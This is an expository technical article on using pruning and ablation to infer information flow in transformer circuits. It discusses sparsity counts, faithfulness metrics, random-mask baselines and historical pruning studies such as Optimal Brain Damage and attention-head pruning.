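# Pruning as Evidence of Information Flow in Neural Networks

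## What does it mean to read information flow off a pruned network?

Pruning means removing parts of a neural network, mainly connections, while trying to preserve its performance. Engineers began using it in the late 1980s to make networks smaller and faster, and found that a network can often lose half or more of its connections and still work as well as before. Researchers now also use pruning to study how a network arrives at its answers. They prune it for a single task and read the surviving connections as a map of where the task's information travels inside the model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. How far the map can be trusted depends on what the experimenter did to the network to produce it.

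### A transformer as a graph

Most recent work of this kind concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it, and two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: on each input, a head computes how much weight each position should give to the others and copies across a transformed version of what stands there. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) work within one position and cannot bring in anything from elsewhere in the text. Leaving out biases and normalisation, layer $i$ changes the stream $x_i$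 to

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads of that layer have added theirs.

Because the stream is a running sum, each component takes in the original input plus the outputs of all earlier components. In the corresponding graph, every component is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first one's output is part of the sum that the second reads. For example, a toy transformer with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP, has eight nodes, including the input and the output. The first-layer heads read only the input (2 edges), the first MLP reads the input and both heads (3), each second-layer head reads four earlier nodes (8 in total), the second MLP reads six (6), and the output reads all seven (7), for a total of 26 edges.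 GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of such a graph, whose edges represent information flow between the nodes. But an edge guarantees only that one node's output can reach another. Whether it carries anything that matters for a given task is an empirical question.

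Besides these edges, "connection" can also mean a weight, which is a single number inside a component, or an attention edge, which lets one position read from another through a particular head on a particular input. A single head in GPT-2 is one node of the graph but has 5,050 attention edges on a text of 100 tokens. If someone claims to have removed 90% of a model's connections, we need to know which kind they counted to understand the claim.

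A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which nodes or edges the experimenter keeps. Masking an edge in a transformer doesn't cut a wire, because all the nodes write into one common sum. To remove the edge from a head $u$ to an MLP $v$, one takes $u$'s contribution out of the sum that $v$ reads and leaves it in the sums that all the other nodes read. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ and $m_{uv}$ is the mask's entry for the edge, then node $v$ receives

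$$\sum_u \big[\, m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, \tilde z_u \,\big].$$

Ablation replaces $z_u$ with the stand-in $\tilde z_u$, which can be zero, the average of $z_u$ over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Ablating only one part tests whether the task needs that part (necessity). Keeping a small circuit and ablating everything else tests whether the circuit is enough by itself (sufficiency). A pruning experiment that reports preserved performance tests sufficiency.

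### From surviving edges to a route

The argument that leads from a pruning result to a claim about information flow has four steps:

1. With most of its edges ablated, the model performs the task about as well as before.
2. So the kept edges are sufficient for the task.
3. So the information that the task needs passed through the kept edges.
4. So the intact model sends that information along those edges.

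Step 2 follows from step 1 almost by the definition of sufficiency, provided the claim is limited to the inputs, score and kind of ablation used. The limit on inputs matters, for example, because a circuit that suffices for one sentence template may fail on another.

Step 3 requires that the stand-in values contain no information about the particular input. If the experimenter ablates with zeros or a fixed average, only the kept edges carry anything that varies from one input to another. When the right answer also varies, the information that determined it must have come through those edges. But a fixed average can still supply what all the examples have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, and the kept edges may carry only the remaining information needed for the task.

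Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because step 3 describes only the pruned model. Suppose that two heads both copy the same name to the last position, and that either copy is enough for the right answer. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set will drop one of them. The surviving head does carry the name in the intact model, but the pruned network shows only part of the route. The error is worse if the surviving head does almost nothing until the other is removed, because the pruned network then shows a route that the intact model barely uses.

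The gap would close if we assumed that the model can do the task by only one route, or nearly one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) name this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They find it implicit in much of the literature on circuits and argue that it is false.

Pruning can show which inputs are enough for a task without showing how the original network did it, and this has been a difficulty since the earliest work on the method. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky trained a tiny network with seven inputs and one hidden unit to tell eastbound from westbound trains by features such as the length of a car or the shape of its load. Either of two pairs of features is enough to do this, but the trained network used nearly all seven inputs, since six of them correlate partly with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky then removed the inputs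 one at a time, retraining the network between cuts, until two were left. In each of 100 runs, the network ended with one of the two sufficient pairs, either long car and triangular load or open car and white wheels.

### Three senses of "information flows here"

Some of the disagreement about pruning results comes from the word "flow", which people use for at least three different things.

Information is present in a signal if someone could work out the answer from the signal alone. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A signal has a causal effect if altering it changes the output. The intact model relies on a signal if it uses that signal to reach its answer on ordinary inputs.

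A network can easily contain information that has little effect on its performance. In another experiment, Mozer and Smolensky gave a network four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so A alone was enough to determine the answer. The trained network's connection strengths still followed the correlations: 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and about zero for D. But removing A increased the error by 5.36, while removing any one of the others barely changed it. So B carries information about the answer and has a sizable connection, but the network hardly needs it.

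The difference between effect and reliance is harder to see. An intervention may push a signal to a value that never occurs in normal use, and the output will then change for reasons unrelated to how the model ordinarily works. A model can also rely on a component whose removal has little effect. GPT-2 contains backup heads, which, as Chen and colleagues recount from earlier work, stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally do the job, and then take it over. The loss from removing one main head is therefore small, which suggests that the model didn't rely on it, while removing all the main heads makes the backups look essential.

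To explain a model, we need information flow in the sense of reliance, where task-relevant information passes along a connection in the intact model and affects its output. A pruning score gives evidence about effects in the pruned model. This is considerably more than a probe gives, but the pruned model performs a different computation from the intact one.

### Which model do the surviving edges describe?

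How different that computation is depends on the kind of experiment, and published work uses three kinds under the one name of pruning.

In fixed-weight pruning, the experimenter searches for a mask without changing the model's weights. The surviving edges describe the original weights running under ablation. Each kept component still computes the same function of its input, but that input has changed because the component no longer receives some of what it used to.

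Sparse retraining changes a trained model's weights while a penalty discourages active connections, so the surviving connections describe the retrained model. That model inherits much from the original, but its heads may have changed function during retraining, and any claim about the original needs a separate comparison. Some studies use a mixed design. Rugina, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks*, averaged a trained model's attention over its training data, masked the position pairs with the lowest averages, and trained again under the mask. Their mask therefore came from one model and their performance figures from another.

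A model trained to be sparse from the start, such as a weight-sparse transformer, has no dense original. Its edges describe the sparse model completely, because it has no other connections. Any conclusion about an ordinary dense model is an argument by analogy.

### From compression to function

The classic paper on pruning had little to do with explanation. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), wanted networks that generalise better, need fewer training examples and run faster. They defined the saliency of a parameter as the change in the training error that deleting it would cause. Testing every deletion would have taken far too long, so they approximated the change in the error $E$ by a Taylor series in the parameters $u_i$:

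$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j,$$

where $g_i$ and $h_{ij}$ are the first and second derivatives of the error. After training has converged the first derivatives are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. They also dropped the last sum, which assumes that the damage from several deletions is the sum of the damage from each. Deleting parameter $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, and its saliency is then $s_k = h_{kk}u_k^2/2$. The recipe is to train, delete some parameters of low saliency, train again and repeat.

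Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and had about 100,000 connections controlled by 2,578 free parameters. The formula predicted the growth in error well for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the neglected cross terms had begun to matter. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, some 60% of the total, and performance on the training and test data barely changed. They saw this as successful compression and did not claim that the remaining parameters showed where the network processed digits.

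Some papers at the time did treat pruning as a way to explain networks. *Skeletonization* lists understanding a network's behaviour among its aims, and it reports that removing a hidden unit often did little harm even without further training. It concludes that the network was not spreading its solution over all the units, which is an inference from pruning to where a function is located. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) mentions rule extraction as a possible benefit, after generalisation, storage and speed. But explanation remained a side interest until two studies of attention heads appeared in May 2019.

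In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off attention heads at test time while keeping the weights fixed. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head or 0 to switch it off. They tested two models. The first was a large English-to-French transformer with three attention mechanisms: one within the encoder, which processes the source sentence; one within the decoder, which produces the translation; and one from the decoder to the encoder. Each mechanism had six layers of 16 heads. The second was BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

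Removing single attention heads had very little effect. The full translation model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human reference. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads one at a time, only 8 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU. Most layers still worked with only one of their 16 heads, but reducing the last decoder-to-encoder layer to its best head lowered the score by 13.56 points.

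To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues scored each head by how strongly the loss responds to its mask variable, $I_h = \mathbb{E}\,|\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \xi_h|$, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. They had described the heads that can be removed singly as redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters, since a head may be dispensable only because another head can do the same work. The neglected cross terms in *Optimal Brain Damage* raise the same problem.

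They also found reasons to think the ranking reflects something about the model. The effects of removing each head on two different test sets correlated above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. They also pruned a smaller translation model at successive stages of training. During the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could prune up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

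Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further towards explaining function by studying what the heads do before pruning any. They identified three roles among the 48 encoder heads of a smaller translation model. Positional heads give their highest attention weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads pick out a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, clearly better than a guess based on typical word distance. One head in the first layer points to the rarest words in the sentence. The heads with these roles were largely the same ones that a separate technique, which traces contributions backwards from the output, ranked as most important in the unpruned model.

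For the pruning itself Voita and colleagues gave every head a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, and the second is the expected number of open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. During training the gates take random values from a distribution that puts nonzero probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1, which lets gradient descent learn an on-or-off choice. In practice nearly all gates ended fully open or fully closed. In this sparse retraining, the encoder's weights changed together with the gates, while the decoder's stayed frozen so that it could not take over the work of pruned encoder heads.

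On English-to-Russian news translation, pruning 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognisable roles were pruned last, and a model with 17 heads left still had all the roles. Voita and colleagues write that this confirms the importance of the specialised heads "directly", which treats survival under pruning as evidence of function.

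The tracing result from the unpruned model independently supports the pruning evidence, which is more than many later studies offer. But Voita and colleagues also report that some functions "drifted" as the number of heads fell, with positional heads beginning to track syntactic relations as well. A head that survives in the pruned encoder may therefore perform a function that another head performed in the original. Freezing the decoder prevented it from taking over the functions of pruned heads, but the remaining encoder heads could still do so.

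With gates on all three kinds of attention, Voita and colleagues could also remove more heads, 69 of 144 (48%), without hurting performance, while Michel and colleagues, who kept the weights fixed, could remove about 20%. The comparison is rough because the models, languages and pruning methods differ, but retraining probably explains much of the gap, since it lets the remaining heads adjust to the loss of the others.

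Voita and colleagues then trained models from random weights with exactly the same heads in each layer as the pruned ones. Their BLEU scores on the news data, with the head counts added up over the three kinds of attention, were:

| Heads left (of 144) | Pruned from the trained model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 (unpruned) | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
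| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

When the models are small, a sparse model trained from the start scores about half a point below a pruned model with the same heads. The list of surviving heads therefore doesn't determine what those heads will do. The pruned model depends partly on the dense model it came from, and a sparse model trained from the start may use its heads differently.

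Later theory has used the 2019 results in two ways. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both studies as a sign of redundancy among heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) repeats the pruning in a simplified model with a known number of hidden features in the data, and finds that roughly one head per feature has to stay for two modified forms of attention. Removable heads are compatible with both redundancy and specialization, because a model can have a specialized head for every feature and also have spare heads. In the simplified model, the remaining heads can be checked against the known number of features, but nobody knows that number for a model trained on real text.

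Researchers have since carried the practice from whole heads down to single edges in language models.

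## How is "most connections removed, accuracy kept" measured?

A pruning result combines the share of connections removed with a score that hardly changed. The share depends on what the experimenter counts as a connection, and the score depends on which inputs the pruned model is tested on and which errors the test can detect.

### What the percentage counts

The sparsity of an intervention depends on what we count. Suppose we switch off one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small while the model processes a text of 64 tokens. This removes 0.23% of the weights in the model's heads and MLPs (196,608 of 84.9 million), 0.64% of the nodes (1 of 156), 0.69% of the attention edges (2,080 of 299,520), and 1.27% of the edges between components (412 of 32,491). The largest of these percentages is more than five times the smallest.

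Researchers who compress language models usually count the weights removed, and the pruned model must still predict all kinds of text. It is usually scored by perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters, and adjusted other weights to compensate, about 1% of the total at any one time. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to 6.66. With 70% of the weights removed it was 10.99, twice the original value, and this was the best result among the methods compared. So "most connections removed, performance kept" is still an overstatement when the connections are individual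 weights and the task is predicting general text.

Studies that count attention edges report that a much smaller share remains. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two language models to use few attention edges. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its attention edges on texts of 64 tokens, and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44% on texts of 512 tokens.

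In causal attention, each position can read from itself and every earlier position, so one head has $n(n+1)/2$ possible edges on a text of $n$ tokens. GPT-2's 0.22% of the 2,080 possible edges on 64 tokens is about 4.6 edges, or 0.07 per token. OLMo's 0.44% of the 131,328 possible edges on 512 tokens is about 578 edges, or 1.1 per token. OLMo's percentage is only twice GPT-2's, but its heads have about 16 times as many active edges per token. Text length alone can produce this difference between the two ratios, since a head that reads from exactly one position for every token has a density of 3.1% on 64 tokens and 0.39% on 512.

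This arithmetic assumes that the denominator is the number of causal pairs. Draye and colleagues describe their measure as the mean number of non-zero edges per head, which doesn't specify whether they divide by the causal pairs or by the full square of positions, almost half of which a causal model can never use. If they divide by the full square, the counts would roughly double, to 9 edges (0.14 per token) for GPT-2 and 1,153 edges (2.3 per token) for OLMo. Their remark that GPT-2 has far fewer than one active edge per token is consistent with either denominator.

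An average per head also makes the model look sparser than it is. At 4.6 edges per head, GPT-2's 144 heads together have about 660 active edges on a 64-token text, or about ten per token. In an ordinary transformer, every permitted attention weight is greater than zero, so the density is 100% unless the experimenter sets a cutoff or, as Draye and colleagues did, adds gates that can close completely.

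When a study prunes edges between components, the circuit it publishes may be smaller than the circuit it tested. Suppose a search on the toy transformer with 26 edges keeps only two, one from the input to a first-layer head and one from that head to the output. Many studies would test this circuit by keeping all seven outgoing edges of the input and all five of the head, so the test would run with 12 edges instead of 2. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of testing on token-copying circuits in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

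Nodes are the coarsest unit. On a prompt that repeats a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 of the original GPT-2's 144 attention heads to recover 90% of its preference for the correct next letter.

| What one counts | Number in GPT-2 small | Share lost with one first-layer head | A recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 84.9 million | 0.23% | LLaMA-2-7B without 50% of its weights: perplexity 6.66 instead of 5.47 on general text (Randrianantenaina and colleagues) |
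| Edges between components | 32,491 | 1.27% | Copying accuracy up to 85 points lower when only the chosen edges stay (Makou and colleagues) |
| Attention edges | 299,520 on 64 tokens | 0.69% | 99.78% inactive in a retrained GPT-2, on general text (Draye and colleagues) |
| Nodes | 156 heads and MLPs | 0.64% | 58% of heads dispensable for one copying prompt (Draye and colleagues) |

How much of a model can be removed also depends on how much it still has to do, because a mask for one task can drop everything that only other tasks need. GPT-2 could lose 58% of its heads on the copying prompt, but Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the heads of a translation model that still had to translate ordinary sentences. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the copying test allowed the preference to fall by a tenth.

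### Kept connections that transmit nothing

Even with an agreed denominator, the number of surviving connections can overstate how many are working. If a mask keeps an edge into a neuron but removes all the edges out of it, whatever arrives there goes no further. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, therefore distinguish direct sparsity, the share of connections that the experimenter removed, from effective sparsity, which also counts the connections that have lost their path from the input or to the output. If a network has $N$ connections, of which the mask keeps $K$ and only $K_{\text{active}}$ still affect the output, then

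$$s_{\text{direct}} = 1 - \frac{K}{N}, \qquad s_{\text{effective}} = 1 - \frac{K_{\text{active}}}{N}.$$

In the paper's example, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 connections, so the direct sparsity is 52%. Five of the remaining ten connections are attached to neurons that have been cut off. Counting those five as removed too gives an effective sparsity of 76%.

The difference between direct and effective sparsity is usually small in moderately pruned networks but can become very large in sparse ones. Vysogorets and Kempe randomly removed 99% of the connections in LeNet-300-100, a small network for recognising digits. Only about 0.1% of the original connections could still affect the output, roughly one in ten of those that remained. A pruning method called SynFlow left no such gap at the same direct sparsity. It prunes in many small steps and gives the lowest possible score to connections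 that can no longer affect the output, so they are among the first removed in the next step. SynFlow had looked far better than other methods at high sparsity, but much of its lead disappeared when Vysogorets and Kempe compared the methods at equal effective sparsity.

Circuits found by pruning have the same problem. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reports experiments that pruned AlexNet, an image-recognition network, while trying to preserve a single feature. When the mask kept 1% of the connections, counted as convolution kernels, 5.7% of the circuits had no path left from the input to the feature. The proportion was 29.8% when the mask kept 0.5%, and 80.7% when it kept 0.1%. Many of the circuits that stayed connected still contained dead ends, and removing these did not change what the circuits computed.

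Edges that lie on no unbroken path from the input to the output don't belong in a map of information flow, and a simple graph search can find them. In a transformer under ablation, however, a head that has lost all its incoming edges still computes an output from the values that replaced them. If these values are fixed averages, the head's outgoing edges carry no information about the particular input, but deleting them may still change the score.

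### What the score can miss

Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is the easiest score to understand. It is also easy to preserve on a narrow test. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used their software library CircuitKIT to prune 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They ranked its parts by importance for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and compared nine ways of making the ranking. These are five of them, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text:

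| Ranking method | BoolQ accuracy, relative to the unpruned model | Perplexity (unpruned: 11.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss) | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-IG (gradient-based edge scores) | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| Weight magnitude | 50.1% | 3,335 |

The model pruned with IBCircuit kept 98.6% of its accuracy on BoolQ, but its perplexity on ordinary text was 14 times as high as before. The remaining parts are enough to choose between yes and no on these questions but far from enough to write English. If the aim was a circuit for BoolQ, this isn't a failure, since such a circuit ought to lose other abilities, but it does limit the claim to BoolQ. The methods also rank differently on the two scores. EAP-IG raised perplexity the least but lowered BoolQ accuracy nearly the most. These results are for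 one model, one task and one random seed.

The lower rows show another weakness of relative accuracy. The unpruned model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so a model that keeps 50.1% of that accuracy answers only 38% correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. "Half the accuracy kept" can describe a model that has lost the ability altogether. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. The original LLaMA-2-7B averaged 60.2% over the seven tests that Randrianantenaina and colleagues used. When they removed 90% of its weights by magnitude alone, its perplexity rose to about 48,000, yet it still averaged 32.8%. Their own method scored 49.2% with 70% of the weights removed. That is 82% of the original score, but it covers only 60% of the gap between the magnitude-pruned model's score and the original's.

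Accuracy also doesn't show whether the pruned model gives the same answers as the original. If 20 correct answers become wrong and 20 wrong ones become correct, both models can get 80 of 100 questions right while disagreeing on 40. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found such flips in language models compressed by several techniques, including quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Accuracy stayed almost the same because the flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out. They recommended reporting the percentage of flips together with a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved.

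The flips may not matter to an engineer if the new answers are as good as the old ones, but they are a serious defect for someone explaining the original model. A circuit that contains the model's mechanism should reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. The 102.7% in the table therefore doesn't count in favour of that circuit, because it can only score higher than the full model by answering some questions differently.

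Cross-entropy is more sensitive than accuracy because it uses the probability that the model gave to each correct token. If the model gave the actual token at position $t$ the probability $q_t(x_t)$, the cross-entropy over $T$ positions is

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log q_t(x_t),$$

and perplexity is $e^{\text{CE}}$. But it compares the pruned model with the text and not with the original model, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out here too. Suppose that the original gives two successive tokens the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the pruned model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.92, although they disagree at both positions.

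The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models directly. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the pruned model's, then

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,\,v} p_t(v)\,\big[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities everywhere, so the swap in the example would raise it. A small positive value is harder to interpret. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the divergence for 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models, and the share of positions where the most likely token changed. (Dutta and colleagues' flips are narrower, because they count only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.) For small disturbances, the share of changed tokens grew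 roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so a divergence four times as large went with about twice as many changes. This is because a small shift in the model's scores moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the shift, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift.

The share of changed tokens per unit of KL divergence varied up to fourfold between combinations of model and text. Much of this variation comes from averaging the divergence over positions. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few positions account for most of the divergence, whereas in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The model with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs when the two results came from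 different models and texts, but in only 0.2% when they came from the same model and text. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the original and compressed models' probabilities, averaged over positions. It gave the wrong order in 1.3% of pairs across different models and texts, and the median ratio of the share of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05.

Neither measure shows how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, by two methods until both copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 on school mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Pruning by magnitude lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, a method that also accounts for the size of the inputs, raised it by 4.8. If a circuit is meant to explain how a model solves such problems, we need to know where the changed tokens are, not only how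 many there are.

### Logit difference and normalised faithfulness

Studies of circuits often replace these general scores with one made for the task, such as the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each token before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. In indirect object identification, a common test task, the model has to complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the bill to". The logit difference here is the logit for "Tom" minus the logit for "Anna".

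To turn it into a percentage we need a zero point, for which researchers use a corrupted prompt, a version of the text that no longer supports the correct answer. Let $y_{\text{clean}}$ and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ be the full model's average logit differences on the original and the corrupted prompts, and $y_{\text{circuit}}$ the circuit's value when everything else is ablated. The normalised faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is then

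$$F(C) = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's preference, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted text. With this normalisation, a coin-tossing model no longer gets credit for keeping "half" its accuracy. When the two reference values are almost equal, the fraction becomes unstable, and CircuitKIT marks the result as invalid instead of reporting a number.

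This score depends only on the logits of the two (or few) tokens that the experimenter chose. If the full model gives "Tom" a logit of 10 and "Anna" 7, and the circuit gives them 4 and 1, the difference is 3 in both cases and $F = 1$. But if the circuit gives "the" a logit of 9, it won't produce either name. Averaging over prompts can also hide large errors. A circuit that recovers 50% of the difference on one prompt and 150% of an equally large difference on another has a faithfulness of exactly 1. Reporting accuracy and KL divergence as well would reveal the first problem, and reporting the spread across prompts would reveal the second.

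Some software restricts $F$ to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide a reversed preference. In Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues kept 70% of the individual channels and neurons for indirect object identification and set the rest to zero. The full model's logit difference was 1.69, favouring the correct name, and the circuit's was −0.57, favouring the wrong one. The faithfulness was −0.35, but clipping it to 0 would have suggested that the circuit had no preference between the names.

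They found a larger reversal in a circuit for refusing harmful requests, which kept 256 of the 364 nodes in the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The normalised score was 0.85 when the other 108 nodes received values from a harmless request, and −2.61 when they were set to zero. With zeros, the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests fell below the full model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. Clipping would change the −2.61 to 0 and hide this reversal, which matters to anyone planning to edit or prune the refusal mechanism.

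### Tolerance, random masks and the whole curve

"Performance kept" has a definite meaning only once the experimenter states how large a loss is acceptable. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares eleven pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model with a perplexity of 5.68. With Pruner-Zero, one of the strongest methods, perplexity was 5.73 after removing 20% of the weights, 5.85 after 30% and 6.18 after 40%. The method can therefore remove 20% of the weights if we accept a 1% rise in perplexity, or 40% if we accept a 10% rise. At 50%, its average accuracy on seven tests was 55.0%, compared with 60.4% before pruning. Circuit studies often accept much larger losses. Draye and colleagues, for example, required their copying circuit to keep 90% of a logit difference. They were stricter when they retrained whole models, allowing the cross-entropy to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25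 to 2.29 for OLMo, or 2% and 4% more perplexity. These thresholds should be fixed before the search, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can make almost any result look like preserved performance.

A good score is also little evidence unless random masks of the same size do worse. Seth and colleagues made this comparison for six language models on two tasks, always keeping 70% of the nodes. In seven of the twelve cases, the random circuits scored zero or below, while the chosen circuit scored above zero. In the other five, the chosen circuit scored between 1.2 and 7.2 times as high as the random ones. The ratio was lowest for Gemma-2-2B on indirect object identification, where a random circuit reached more than 80% of the chosen circuit's score, so the score is little evidence of which nodes matter in that case. Comparing the chosen circuit with many random ones, and dividing its advantage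 by the standard deviation of their scores, would show whether such a difference could be luck.

For a fair comparison, the random masks should match the chosen one in the share of connections kept in each layer and the number of active connections, as well as in total size. A mask may do well because it leaves the right number of connections in each layer, regardless of which ones they are. Vysogorets and Kempe found that random pruning with well-chosen shares per layer performed as well as or better than more sophisticated methods when pruning came before training. The number of active connections, which determines effective sparsity, matters because a random mask may disconnect much of the network and make a weak baseline. Shuffling an existing mask within its layers can have the opposite effect. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) notes that shuffling may reconnect dead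 edges and so give the random version more active connections than the original mask had.

Finally, a single pair of numbers hides how performance changes with size. Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B in steps to several sparsities, once without changing the surviving weights and once with the small adjustments described above. The perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

| Weights removed | Surviving weights unchanged | Some surviving weights adjusted |
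|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 50% | 8.31 | 6.66 |
| 70% | 22.52 | 10.99 |
| 90% | 463 | 20.98 |
| 95% | 5,438 | 28.56 |
| 99% | 8,889 | 46.13 |

With 50% of LLaMA's weights removed, the two procedures give fairly similar results. With 90% removed, the model still predicts text moderately well if the remaining weights are trained further, but it is useless if they are left unchanged. So, at least for the masks this method finds, a tenth of the original weights can't account for most of the model's performance without further training, although the 90% result with training might suggest that they can.

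Reports of pruning results should also state the amount of training. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives three results for the same model with 95% of its weights removed. Its method reached a perplexity of 24.34 after training on 67 million tokens and 13.48 after 524 million. SparseGPT, which prunes in one step without further training, reached 5,619. All three pruned models have the same number of connections, so the differences come from which weights survived and how much training had changed them.

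## How are the connections that stay chosen?

In principle, the choice of connections is an optimisation problem. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the full model's output probabilities on prompt $x$, and $q_C(\cdot \mid x)$ those of the circuit $C$ with everything else ablated. Among all circuits with at most $k$ edges, we want the one that solves

$$\min_{C:\,|C| \le k}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_C(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

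The toy transformer has 26 edges, so we could try every subset. There are about 67 million, and testing a thousand per second would take less than 19 hours. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. Even if we count only circuits of exactly 400 edges, there are more than $10^{900}$.

Testing each edge once and keeping the most important ones doesn't solve the problem either, because edges interact. For example, the two heads from earlier, A and B, both copy the right name to the last position. Removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both ruins the answer. Every practical method is a shortcut, and different methods treat such pairs differently.

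### Removing the smallest weights

The simplest shortcut is to delete the weights closest to zero. In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) tested two common versions. Gradual magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in many small steps during training. The lottery-ticket procedure trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values before training, and repeats.

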